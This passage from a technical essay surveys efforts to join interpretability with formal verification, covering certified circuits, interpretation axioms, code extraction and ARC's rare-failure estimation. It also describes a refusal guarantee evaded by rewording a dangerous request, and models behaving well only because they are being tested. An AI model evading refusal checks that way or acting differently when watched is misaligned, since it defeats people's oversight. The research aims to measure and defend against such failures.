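The sampling-based version took less than a third of a second on average. The certified circuits were all robust by design, because the method removes a component only when the verifier has proved that the smaller circuit is still faithful. They needed only about one to three extra components on average. The comparison somewhat favors certification, though, because the other method used only three images. A researcher who also tested slightly altered images would probably have caught some of the failures without a verifier.

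For the classifiers, the property tested requires only that the circuit's score for the correct label stay within a tolerance of the network's score (2 for digits and photographs, 5 for traffic signs), so another label's score could still rise and change the circuit's answer. In a further test on MNIST, the researchers required the correct label to keep at least half its original lead over the runner-up. By that standard, 73% of the sampling-based circuits were robust, with an average of 5.2 neurons, compared with 12.0 in the certified circuits.

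Larger regions require larger circuits. When each pixel value in the digit images could change by up to 0.05 instead of 0.01, the certified circuits grew to 28.8 of the 34 neurons on average, and none of the sampling-based ones were robust. For TaxiNet, doubling the radius from 0.005 to 0.01 left 7.9 of the eight filters in the circuit. A circuit that includes nearly the whole network is faithful but doesn't simplify it, so a circuit certified for a much larger region may explain little.

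The researchers also tested patching-robustness. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits they found with zero or mean ablation were robust, depending on the network and the method. The certified circuits were similar in size. On CIFAR-10, each certified circuit took about 90 minutes and kept about 66 of the 72 filters. The verifier ran out of time on 31% of the checks of the ordinary CIFAR-10 circuits, and the percentages exclude those cases.

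One run of the minimality experiment certified a circuit with no components. The researchers excluded it as a rare case in which the property held vacuously, but it points to a weakness in the definition. The replacement activations come from images almost identical to the original, so they still carry nearly all the information about it. If the neighbourhood is small enough, the network can produce almost the same output even when every component's activations are replaced. Patching-robustness therefore shows that small changes outside the circuit don't matter much, whereas resampling ablation tests whether the circuit can do without the information outside it.

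### What a certificate adds to an explanation

Within the stated region, a certificate rules out errors that no amount of sampling can rule out. Certification can also reveal parts of a circuit that ordinary tests miss. In one CIFAR-10 example, the certified circuit for a picture of a bird included a first-layer filter that the sampling-based circuit lacked. This filter responded strongly to the lower part of the altered image, where most of the changes were. The researchers informally suggest that it may help stabilize the output there.

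A circuit can be certified without anyone knowing what its parts mean. For example, a certificate for a 16-neuron circuit in a digit classifier establishes that these neurons are enough to reproduce a score near three particular images, but not what any of them detects or why the classifier recognizes a 7. Even exact agreement on every input leaves these questions open. In the XOR network, the circuit with v₁ alone copies x₂, while the circuit with v₂ and v₄ recovers x₂ from two other quantities. Both are faithful and subset-minimal, and they share no components.

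A certificate also doesn't show that the network's behaviour is acceptable. If a slight change to a stop sign makes the network read it as a speed limit, a faithful circuit should reproduce the mistake. Some conclusions about a certified circuit do hold for the network. For example, if the circuit's score for the correct label never falls below 10 and the tolerance is 2, the network's score never falls below 8. But to produce the certificate, the verifier has already had to analyse the whole network on the region it covers, so verifying a single property directly on the network would usually be simpler.

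Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, guarantee something different. They address the problem that a discovery algorithm may return another circuit when researchers change a few of the examples that define the behaviour. Their method runs the algorithm on many random subsets of the examples and counts how often it selects each component. If nearly all the runs agree, the method certifies the component as in or out of the circuit, and otherwise it abstains. The theorem states, with a chosen level of confidence, that certified decisions stay the same if someone adds, deletes or replaces up to r examples, where

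r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p

rounded down. Here p is the probability of leaving out each example, and τ is the share of runs that have to agree. With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, the guarantee covers five changes.

This method doesn't need a verifier, so it works on larger models, including GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. Anani and colleagues report circuits for language tasks with up to 80% fewer connections at the same or better accuracy. However, the theorem is about the stability of the discovery procedure, and doesn't show that the circuit agrees with the network. An algorithm that returned the same wrong circuit for every set of examples would still be stable. The accuracy results are evidence that the method isn't doing this, but they come from ordinary tests.

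### Axioms for a whole interpretation

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, by Nils Palumbo and colleagues, sets out conditions that an interpretation assigning meanings to a network's parts should meet. Its approach comes from abstract interpretation, a way of analysing programs that replaces exact values with simpler descriptions. For example, someone who only wants the sign of a product can ignore the sizes of the numbers and multiply their signs. Interval bound propagation applies the same idea to neural networks, replacing each exact activation with a range.

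Palumbo and his co-authors divide the network into a sequence of steps and require the interpretation to have the same number of steps. An abstraction function translates the network's activations into the interpretation's variables, and a concretization function translates them back. The first axiom, for example, requires that at each step i

Pr[abstraction(nᵢ(x)) = hᵢ(x)] ≥ 1 − ε

where nᵢ(x) stands for the network's activations after step i, hᵢ(x) for the interpretation's variables at the same point, and Pr for the probability over a stated distribution of inputs. The four main axioms differ in how much of the network the interpretation stands in for and in where the results have to match.

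| Axiom | What the interpretation carries out | What has to match |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prefix equivalence | every step up to step i | the variables after step i |
| 2. Component equivalence | step i alone | the variables after step i |
| 3. Prefix replaceability | every step up to step i | the network's final output |
| 4. Component replaceability | step i alone | the network's final output |

For the third and fourth axioms, the researchers translate the interpretation's result back into activations and run the rest of the network on them. Two further axioms concern whether someone could compile the interpretation back into a network with the same weights, or at least the same architecture. The researchers leave these for future work.

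Testing each step separately isn't enough, because errors can build up. If each step is wrong on at most 1% of inputs, the best general guarantee after i steps is an error of at most i%, so the guarantee is useless after 100 steps. The researchers demonstrated this buildup by corrupting the first step of an interpretation. The results of testing later steps in isolation didn't change, but the error in the final output rose from 1.3% to 3.2%.

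In standard abstract interpretation, the simplified description has to cover every value that can occur. Palumbo and his co-authors require agreement only with high probability, which they estimate by counting disagreements on test inputs. They report the upper ends of 95% confidence intervals. Even when an interpretation made no errors on about 80,000 test formulas, they could conclude only that its error rate was probably below 0.004%.

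### The 2-SAT transformer

The researchers' main example, the small transformer that solves 2-SAT puzzles, is right 99.76% of the time. They interpret it as working in three steps. The first reads the formula as a list of conditions. The second uses 34 of the 512 neurons in the last block to evaluate the formula with different true and false values for the variables. Neuron 10, for example, is active when the formula holds with the first variable true and the others false. The third step answers "satisfiable" if any of the 34 neurons is active.

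| Axiom | Read the conditions | Evaluate assignments | Combine the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | 0.004% | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Component equivalence | 0.004% | 18.2% | 0.4% |
| Prefix replaceability | 4.2% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Component replaceability | 4.2% | 1.3% | 0.4% |

The interpretation, which describes each neuron with a small decision tree, was wrong about at least one of the 34 neurons on 18.2% of the formulas. The researchers also tried a simpler interpretation, in which a neuron is active whenever the formula holds under any assignment on a list. It was wrong about the neurons on 30.9% of formulas, but its final answer differed from the model's on only 0.3%. A researcher who compared only the answers would have preferred the simpler interpretation, even though it describes the inside of the network less accurately.

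That 0.3% is close to the model's own error rate of 0.24%, possibly because the simpler interpretation describes a correct way to solve the puzzle and so disagrees with the model mainly where the model is wrong. If so, it misses most of the model's errors, which someone checking for dangerous behaviour would most want to know about.

The results also depend on the translations. The researchers counted a neuron as active if its value was at least 0.5, but they gave each active neuron a value of 2 when they turned the second step's result back into activations. Without this amplification, the decision-tree interpretation changed the model's answer on about 25% of formulas. They also tested an earlier explanation of a network for modular addition. It matched perfectly when they treated intermediate values with the same effect on the output as equal, but it failed on every input when they instead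 rounded the values in its second step to one decimal place. An analyst who can choose any translation can hide part of the computation in it. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest limiting translations to simple ones, such as linear functions.

Some of the evidence covers every formula. The researchers used the weights to calculate limits on where the first block can direct its attention. In every condition after the first, the second variable's position always gives most of its attention to that condition. The final position, where the model gives its answer, always spreads its attention almost evenly, giving each of the 41 positions between 2.1% and 2.9%. These limits support the claim that the first block reads the conditions, but proving the first axiom for that step would also require showing that the remaining attention never changes which condition the translation returns.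 Nobody could prove exact agreement for the second step, because the tests found formulas on which the interpretation and the network disagree.

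## Guarantees that hold only if an interpretation is right

The interpretation of the 2-SAT transformer had an exact standard, because a short calculation settles whether a formula holds under a given assignment, but nobody has such a calculation for whether a request to a chatbot is dangerous. The commenter beneath Casper's post suggested instead writing the specification in terms of features that the network has already learned and proving a relation between them. The result is a conditional guarantee, because the proved relation applies to dangerous requests only if people have interpreted the features correctly.

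Another proposal is to extract the algorithm a network has learned as ordinary code, verify the code, and run it in place of the network. This also relies on unproven steps, but a mistake in interpreting the network does less damage.

### A specification written over features

Suppose researchers have found a direction d in a language model's activations that they take to represent a dangerous request, and a direction r in a later layer that they take to represent refusal. The specification could be

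if d · h(x) ≥ 1, then r · k(x) ≥ 1, for every request x in X

where h(x) and k(x) are the activations at the two layers once the model has read x. The dot stands for the weighted sum that measures how active a feature is, and a feature counts as active from 1 upwards. In the standard form, P is d · h(x) ≥ 1 and Q is r · k(x) < 1, so a counterexample is a request that activates the danger feature but not the refusal feature. Nobody has to define danger in terms of words, or explain how the layers in between connect the two features.

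The verifier still has to cover every request in X. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible requests of 100 tokens. The verifier could instead start from the earlier of the two layers and check every list of activations in some region where the danger feature is active. But that region will include activations that no text produces, so the verifier may return a counterexample that could never occur. If the researchers shrink the region to the range they have seen in tests, they are assuming that no other request produces activations outside it. Either way, the verifier would have to compute useful bounds for transformer layers far larger than those in VNN-COMP.

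### A true theorem and a harmful answer

Even if someone found such a proof, the model could still answer a dangerous request. Consider a toy model in which n is 1 if a request names a poison and 0 otherwise, i is 1 if it asks for instructions and 0 otherwise, and s is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the request reads like fiction, which weakens refusal. The two features are

danger = max(0, n + i − 1)

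refusal = max(0, 2 · danger − s)

For every possible input, if the danger feature is 1, the refusal feature is at least 1, because 2 − s cannot be less than 1. If a user asks for the same instructions but describes the poison by its effects instead of naming it, n is 0, both features are 0, and the model answers. The theorem is still true, because it covers only requests that activate the danger feature.

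The error is in the label. The researchers called the feature "dangerous request" because it was active on the dangerous requests they tried, but those requests all named a poison, so "asks how to use a named poison" would also have fit the evidence. Causal scrubbing has a similar weakness.

To conclude that the model refuses dangerous requests, someone would need to know that:

- every dangerous request activates the danger feature;
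- the refusal feature is active whenever the danger feature is;
- the model really does refuse whenever the refusal feature is active.

The verifier proves only the relation between the two features. The link from the refusal feature to an actual refusal may also fail, for example if the model begins with an apology and then gives the instructions anyway. If the danger feature misses 2% of dangerous requests, and the model complies with another 1% despite an active refusal feature, it complies with 3% in total. A proof about the layers in between can't reduce either figure. These percentages hold only for a fixed mix of requests, and an attacker can keep rewording a request until the danger feature misses it.

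The axioms in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* formalize something like the meaning of an interpretation's variables. To apply them to the danger feature, researchers would need the correct value of "dangerous" for each request. They could ask people to label a sample and estimate how often the feature agrees with the labels, but this would give a statistical result about requests like those in the sample. If they had an exact definition of a dangerous request, they could put it directly into the specification and would not need the feature.

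If researchers trust the danger feature, a developer can take a simpler approach and add a few lines of software that decline the request whenever the feature is active. The refusal then follows by construction, without any proof about the layers in between. The software would miss the same reworded requests as the proved model.

A proof is more useful when a developer can't get the same guarantee by adding a switch. Some advocates of combining the two fields want interpretability to work like software debugging, in which engineers trace a failure to a mechanism, change that mechanism, and show that the change has removed the failure and broken nothing else on a stated set of inputs. They argue that the last step needs formal methods, because testing a sample of those inputs can't establish that something never happens on any of them. They are right about sampling, but even with a proof that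 a circuit never activates a forbidden feature, someone still has to find out whether the feature covers everything its name suggests.

### Replacing the network with code

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, would avoid verifying large neural networks altogether. They want powerful AI systems to run as proof-carrying code, an idea that George Necula introduced in 1998. Such software comes with a proof that it meets a specification, and the computer checks the proof before it runs the software. They divide the work into four steps:

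1. Discover the algorithms and knowledge that the task requires.
2. Write the specification.
3. Write code that meets the specification.
4. Prove that the code meets it.

For many tasks, such as translation, machine learning already discovers better algorithms than people do, but these algorithms are inside a neural network. Tegmark and Omohundro consider the inner workings of language models "far too messy" for easy verification, so the algorithms have to be extracted first. One option is to have the AI system write down what it has learned, as a scientist can write down how objects fall. They worry that only a system with human-level intelligence could do this, and that by the time one exists it might be too late. The other option is to have a second AI system study the weights of the first, which amounts to automated mechanistic interpretability.

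AI systems would also find the proofs. People would keep control of the specification, with help from AI, and no AI system would be allowed to write the program that checks the proofs. In the long run, Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware that will not run powerful software without a proof.

This plan doesn't need a faithful explanation of the network. If the extraction tool gets the network wrong, the code will behave differently from the network, but the proof will still hold for the code. The developer may end up with a worse translator or no proof, but any guarantee she gets will hold as long as she runs the code instead of the network.

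Tegmark and Omohundro do not expect the replacement to perform worse. They argue that neural networks have an advantage in learning because training can improve their weights in small steps, but that this advantage disappears once training is over. However, their argument depends on the learned algorithm having a form orderly enough to verify. Anyone can write out a network's weights and arithmetic as a program, but that program is as hard to verify as the network.

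They call their approach the only path to AI that people can be sure of controlling. They argue partly from Gödel's completeness theorem, concluding that if a safety property of a finite computer has no proof, there must be some way to violate the property, which a powerful AI system might find. But a proof can exist and still be too long for anyone to find or check. Failing to find one therefore doesn't show that the system is unsafe, and a rule against running unproved software would exclude some safe systems along with the dangerous ones.

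### What researchers have extracted so far

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a fully automated method for turning examples of a simple task into code. MIPS first trains a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a short list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. The method searches for the smallest network that gets every answer in a test batch right, then rewrites that network's weights in a simpler but equivalent form.

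In the binary addition task, the network reads two numbers digit by digit, starting from the right. When the researchers plotted 10,000 of its hidden states, the points formed four tight clusters. MIPS interprets these as the four combinations of two bits, the digit to output and the carry. Once it replaces each cluster with its pair of bits, the network becomes a lookup table, and MIPS searches for short formulas that reproduce the table. If s and t are the next two digits and c is the carry, the result is

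output digit = s XOR t XOR c

new carry = 1 if s + t + c > 1, and 0 otherwise

This is the method that children learn at school, in base 2.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, meaning that the extracted program was always right. The language model GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 when given examples of inputs and outputs and three attempts to write a program for each task. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not. The benchmark excludes every task that the recurrent networks failed to learn perfectly, so MIPS extracted a correct program from about half of a set of small networks already known to work.

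It often failed on tasks similar to ones it solved. It could add in base 2 but not in bases 3 to 7, and it could find the parity of the last three bits but not of the last four. Sometimes the clusters were slightly blurred, which put a few wrong entries in the lookup table, and the search then found no formula. In other cases the network had stored information as continuous quantities instead of distinct states. The code was not always readable either. The code for summing the last five numbers was either a plain sum of five variables or a set of formulas with constants such as 480 and −187, depending on whether the researchers had simplified the network first.

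Michaud and colleagues verified one of the 32 programs, the binary adder, which appears to be the toy example from the talk *Provably Safe AI*. They translated it from Python into Dafny and added by hand the annotations that the proof needed. The specification in their code is limited to ten-digit binary numbers, although they describe the proof as covering any binary numbers. There are only about a million pairs of ten-digit binary numbers, so they could also have tested every pair.

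Later work moved from recurrent networks to transformers. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, designed a transformer that is easier to turn into code. It stores its intermediate results as separate numbers, each attention head learns to copy a value from a single position, and each small block of neurons normally combines only two numbers. To find out whether the last two bits differ, for example, a trained network computes something very close to

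x + y − 2xy

which equals x XOR y for bits x and y. The extracted programs were fully accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers, compared with 21 for MIPS on the same tasks. The method also handled five tasks with continuous quantities, such as the height of a falling object, which MIPS cannot do. Its program for binary addition was 99% accurate. That sounds close to success, but a program with any errors has no correctness proof. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their design gives up some of what an ordinary transformer can express.

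*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) translates ordinary small transformers into RASP, a family of programming languages whose operations mirror those of a transformer. The translation is exact if linear steps can replace the network's normalization steps, which rescale its activations, but an exact translation may be enormous. For one network that finds the most frequent character in a string, it had 16,201,616 lines. The researchers then removed every part that made little difference to the answers, which left three lines that count the characters and favour the most common one.

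Huang and colleagues trained their networks on sequences of fewer than 50 items and tested them on sequences of up to 150. They counted an extraction as successful if the program matched the network on at least 90% of randomly sampled inputs. For networks that could handle the longer sequences, extraction worked on all eight algorithmic tasks and on nine of 14 tasks about the grammar of simple artificial languages. It failed for the other networks, which may not have learned any simple algorithm. A proof about the 16-million-line translation would apply to the network, as long as the linear replacement was exact, but nobody could read the program. A proof about a short program would be much easier to find and understand, but the network might behave differently on up to a tenth of inputs.

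Nobody has extracted a whole language model in this way. Huang and colleagues think a language model probably couldn't be written as a simple RASP program, because its training data are so varied, though it may contain simple programs for particular tasks.

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) tried replacing parts of existing language models. They showed Claude Sonnet 4 examples of individual heads' attention patterns and had it write Python programs that predict those patterns from the text alone. The programs for four models cost about $150 in total. The predictions of the best program for each head overlapped with the true pattern by an average of 69% in GPT-2 and 79% in Llama-3B.

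Replacing a quarter of the heads' patterns with programs raised perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word, by as little as 16% on average. But in TinyLlama, another of the models, deleting these heads did no more harm than replacing them, so the heads that were easiest to describe apparently contributed little. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, the programs did better than deletion at every level tested. Even in those models, a program replaces only the attention pattern, and the network still computes what information to pass along.

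*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) comes closer to what Tegmark and Omohundro have in mind, because it verifies part of a model that actually runs. It replaces selected attention heads in a GPT-2-sized model with synthesized programs, then adjusts the remaining weights under restrictions so that training cannot create a new route around the programs. The verified part is a circuit with three connections that chooses the right closing quotation mark. The result is exact for all 1,280 prompts in a declared set, but it concerns one small decision, and the set is small enough to run through the model one prompt at a time.

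These results don't yet support the expectation that verified code can match a large network's performance. Researchers have extracted exact programs from small networks trained on tasks that programmers could already solve. In language models, where extraction would matter most, the programs are approximate and cover only some of the components.

### Does one unproved premise make the whole informal?

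Casper asked whether verification is still formal when the specification is written over features. His doubt applies to the conclusion that the model refuses dangerous requests, which depends on an unproved premise, but not to the theorem about the two directions. That theorem would still be true if the researchers had called the features 4,117 and 902, and a report that used those numbers would be less likely to mislead readers.

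Defenders of the proposal can reply that this standard would rule out all verification of systems that people use. Every proof about such a system relies on an unproved match between the specification and what people want, and that match can fail, as it did for the ACAS Xu property that turned out to be too strict. Tegmark and Omohundro give computer security as an example of something easy to specify, with the requirement that nobody should be able to gain access without valid credentials. But an intruder with a stolen password has valid credentials. Similarly, the specification for the binary adder uses ten-digit arithmetic that drops the final carry. By that specification, 1,023 + 1 is 0, so a program proved to meet it will give a wrong answer to a user who expects 1,024.

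The guarantee for ACAS Xu also depends on an interpretation. The proof is about five numbers, which describe another aircraft only if the instruments are working. Someone could argue that a feature is just another instrument, which measures danger as radar measures distance.

| Case | What the proof establishes | What someone still has to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | The network gives acceptable advice for every set of readings in a range | The readings are accurate, and the property describes safe advice |
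| Refusal | The refusal feature is active whenever the danger feature is | Every dangerous request activates the danger feature, and the refusal feature leads to a refusal |
| Extracted code | The code meets its specification | The specification describes what people want |

All three cases have the same logical form, so in that sense they differ only in degree, but the difference matters a great deal. Engineers build radar to measure distance, and they can test it against known distances to find out how large its errors are. The danger feature is a list of perhaps thousands of numbers that training produced without anyone designing it to measure danger, and reviewers can't tell what it covers just by reading the numbers. Further training doesn't change what a distance in metres means, but it may change what the feature's direction represents, so the developer would have to check the interpretation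 again as well as the proof.

The most important difference is how much of the original problem remains in the unproved premise. Checking whether a radar is accurate is much easier than checking every piece of advice that a collision-avoidance network could give, so a proof that assumes an accurate radar settles most of the problem. A proof settles very little if it assumes that a feature responds to every dangerous request, however worded, because checking that is about as hard as checking whether the model refuses every such request.

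Interpretations can be easier to check when features have simpler meanings. For example, people can write a rule for whether a piece of text is inside quotation marks, so they can compare a feature for it with the right answer on every prompt in a declared set. But when people can write such a rule, they could usually have written the specification without the feature. The proposal was meant for concepts like danger and dishonesty, for which nobody can write the rule and the unproved premise is hardest to check.

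## Estimates that fall between explanation and proof

The proposals in the last section still include a proof, although they leave the interpretation unproved. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) would give up the proof as well. In 2024 it described its research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability and formal verification, using a deep understanding of a network to verify that it will not behave dangerously in unforeseen situations. But it also called provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal. It wants explanations written in mathematics instead of ordinary language, so that a computer can use them to calculate a best estimate of, for example, how often a network will do something dangerous.

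### Why ARC gave up on proofs

A proof has to account for every possible interaction between the parts of a network, including those unrelated to the behaviour in question. Each interaction adds an error term that needs a worst-case bound. In the max-of-four transformer these errors mostly cancelled, but nobody found a short argument showing that they had to cancel.

ARC considers this one example of how hard it is for mathematicians to prove a lack of structure. The digits of π look random, and 0 seems to turn up a tenth of the time, but nobody has proved that it does. Nor has anyone proved the Collatz conjecture, which says that repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1 always leads to 1. People expect both claims to be true because of simple arguments from probability.

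ARC's example from interpretability is the pair of curve-detecting neurons described in the first section. The weights between them suggest that the early neuron activates the late one. To prove anything about the late neuron from these weights, someone would have to rule out interference from every other neuron, including any "anti-early curve detector" that cancels the early neuron's effect. Researchers who study circuits instead assume that there is no such neuron because nobody has pointed one out, and most people in the field consider that reasonable.

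A heuristic explanation turns this habit into a method. The default assumption is that there is no structure beyond what people have pointed out, and the conclusion is a best guess on that basis. For π, this means treating the digits as random and estimating that a tenth of them are 0. The conclusion is defeasible, meaning open to revision when someone points out more structure. If someone discovered the anti-early curve detector, the estimate for the late neuron would change, whereas a correct proof would have allowed for the detector from the start.

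ARC tried this on the max-of-four transformer. Its explanation roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. ARC reports that its estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds, including the cubic proof's 95.31%.

### Counting surprise

A proof of a network's accuracy has a length and a bound, and Gross and colleagues used both to judge how much understanding it contained. ARC's equivalent for heuristic explanations is surprise accounting, which measures both sides of the trade-off in bits. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so correctly calling a coin toss carries one bit. The formula is

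total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first term counts how often the explanation relies on something that happened to work out. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still looks given the explanation.

ARC's worked example is a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs, which feed into a top half and a bottom half. Each half is a tree of seven AND and OR gates, with NOT gates on some of the wires, and a final OR gate joins the halves. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

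| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each of the 256 outputs is like a coin toss. The first improvement is to notice that the last gate is an OR, which adds one bit of surprise because it could equally have been an AND. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of its four input combinations, so the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106.25 bits.

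The next step compares the two halves wire by wire. Exactly one wire has a NOT gate in each of the eight pairs that come straight from the inputs, while both or neither have one in each of the seven later pairs. Checking these 15 pairs takes 15 bits. Corresponding wires therefore start as exact opposites, with a correlation of −1. They stay opposites if they pass through gates of different kinds, but become uncorrelated if the gates are of the same kind. Since nobody has yet noticed a pattern in the gates, the explanation treats both cases as equally likely, and the correlation halves at each of three layers, to −0.125. This raises the chance that the final gate outputs TRUE from 0.75 to 0.78125 and saves about 15.08 bits, barely more than the 15 bits used.

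The last step is to notice that wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. Checking this takes seven more bits. Together with the earlier step, it means that the bottom half always gives the opposite of the top half, because by De Morgan's laws "not (a and b)" is the same as "(not a) or (not b)". One half must therefore be TRUE, so no surprise remains.

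This final explanation is also a proof, though ARC doesn't expect the best explanation always to be one. If the circuit computed a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input, nobody could expect to find a better explanation than one that treats the output as random. To judge whether a better explanation might exist, ARC compares the total surprise with the amount of selection that went into producing the behaviour. The circuit's designer built one half at random, then copied and negated it, so there is no further structure to find unless some arose by accident.

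Under surprise accounting, a lookup table can explain a network that has memorized facts, unless another explanation has a lower total surprise. But the method is easier to apply to this circuit than to a neural network, whose weights and activations vary continuously. A researcher who tried to extend it to networks found several ways to measure the surprise of an explanation, including its length and the computation it requires, but could not reconcile them.

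### The Matching Sampling Principle

In 2025 ARC adopted a more practical standard, which is to do at least as well as random sampling. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) considers a developer with a program that labels a model's outputs as catastrophic or harmless. She wants to train the model until catastrophes are extremely rare, so she needs to know how often they occur. She can run the model on random inputs and count, but if catastrophes are very rare she will probably never see one.

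Knowing the structure of a system could reduce the number of samples needed to estimate the probability of a rare failure. Suppose that an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions are all met, and that each is met for one input in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring this directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but about three million are enough to estimate the three separate probabilities and multiply them.

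ARC conjectures that structure can always make up for the lack of samples. According to its Matching Sampling Principle, every type of network has an estimator that, given a suitable explanation of a particular network, satisfies

(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × variance of the output

in about the time it takes to run the network 1/ε² times. This is the typical squared error from averaging 1/ε² random samples, so the estimator must be as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. The explanation can't be much longer than the network's list of weights. To prevent it from simply stating the answer, ARC also requires the estimator to handle a whole family of related questions, with the error averaged over a random choice among them. If an estimator can match sampling on every network, ARC expects it to do much better on trained networks, because they have more structure to exploit.

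The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it must never assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose a simple argument suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network is then run on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and outputs 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, while a mechanistic estimate would be 100/2ⁿ, which is practically 0, because the 100 results are not evidence about the other inputs without an explanation of why they should be. ARC believes that if the output really is always 1, there is a short explanation of why, and the estimator may return 1 only after receiving it.

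The summary of *Low probability estimation*, a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, suggests the principle may offer a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. It can't yet, because the principle itself relies on the undefined word "mechanistic".

The rule guards against the possibility that a model might behave well because it is being tested, which would make its behaviour in 100 tests a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. ARC also applies the rule to the parts of a network, so a researcher may not conclude that two neurons are correlated because they were correlated on 100 samples.

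The network y = |x| + 1000·ReLU(x − 0.999) shows what such an estimate could add. Random tests tend to miss its last term, but someone who reads the weights can calculate that y exceeds 1 for about one input in 2,000. If the last term were 1,000,000·ReLU(x − 0.999999), the calculation would be no harder, and the answer would be about one in two million. A verifier would only show that the claim y ≤ 1 is false and give a counterexample.

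People can follow this calculation, but ARC does not expect to follow the explanations of large networks. These explanations could be as long and incomprehensible as the networks themselves, because they are meant for an algorithm. ARC contrasts this "full, algorithmic understanding" with the partial, human understanding that most interpretability researchers want.

### An estimator for random networks

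ARC has carried out this plan most fully for untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) estimates the average output of an MLP with random weights over Gaussian inputs. The calculation uses the particular network's weights, so the estimate differs from one network to another.

The method tracks cumulants, a series of statistics that begins with means, variances and covariances and continues with correlations among three or more activations. It starts with the known cumulants of the inputs and estimates those of each layer's activations in turn, through to the output. It keeps only the lower-order cumulants because there are too many higher-order ones to track. Keeping more usually makes the estimate more accurate but takes longer.

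For wide networks, this method gives more accurate estimates than sampling, both in theory and in experiments, including ones on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that the method never runs the network, and calls the result an early step. The researchers also used the method to train one network to imitate another of a different width.

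The method gets worse as networks get deeper. ARC has launched a public contest with the company AIcrowd to improve on ARC's algorithms. One contestant tried a version of the published method on networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons and measured an error about 39 times that of a sampling method using the same amount of computation.

Training is the bigger obstacle because it can make the higher-order cumulants matter, while with random weights they are usually small enough to ignore. ARC therefore did not expect the method to work even on a two-layer network with only the second layer trained. In 2025, it reported substantial but incomplete progress on that case using a different method.

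### Why ARC wants to watch networks train

An estimator for a trained network needs an explanation of what the network has learned, and studying the finished weights may not be enough to find one. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be obfuscated so that someone reading the code cannot feasibly learn anything beyond its output for each input. A neural network is a program, so in the worst case its weights could hide its algorithm in the same way. This threatens both ordinary mechanistic interpretability and ARC's version, although nobody has shown that training produces such weights.

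ARC proposes building the explanation while the network trains, recording each new piece of structure as it appears. It conjectures that this need not take much longer than the training. If it took equally long, the total computation would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe. The estimator would not check whether the explanation is true. ARC thinks this is acceptable because the accuracy guarantee would apply to the training and explaining process as a whole, on average over its random choices. A regulator who received only the finished weights and the explanation therefore could not check the estimate independently.

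*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) describes a plan as one ARC researcher sees it, not necessarily as the whole organisation does. Developers would turn the structure they observe during training into advice for an estimator, use the estimator to calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure, and then train the model to lower that probability.

He says ARC has no general way to identify structure or write it down, and does not fully understand "a single non-trivial problem of this type". Its estimators rely on a mathematically defined range of inputs, but the requests people send to a chatbot are known only from examples. ARC is willing to learn about those requests by sampling, because nobody has optimized them to deceive anyone, but it has spent little time on the details.

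The plan also needs a mathematical definition of good behaviour, which he considers the most neglected part. This is the specification problem again, and better estimates would not solve it. A related idea, mechanistic anomaly detection, would flag outputs that look good for an unusual reason, such as a hacked camera, but nobody has managed to state it as a precise conjecture.

### How far ARC understands very small networks

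ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. ARC offers them as test cases for attempts to understand networks completely. It defines an explanation of a network as a mechanistic estimate of how well the network performs. ARC counts a network as fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimization used to select its weights.

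ARC has spent longest on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest has 10 parameters and reads two numbers, x₁ and x₂, so it has to pick the smaller one. It makes a mistake about once in 13,000 pairs. ARC also wrote a version by hand that makes no mistakes. After reading both numbers, its two neurons have the same activations, h₁ and h₂, as the network in the first section that computes the distance between its inputs. The score for the first position is h₂ − h₁, which equals x₂ − x₁, and the score for the second is h₁ − h₂, which equals x₁ − x₂. The smaller number therefore always gets the higher score.

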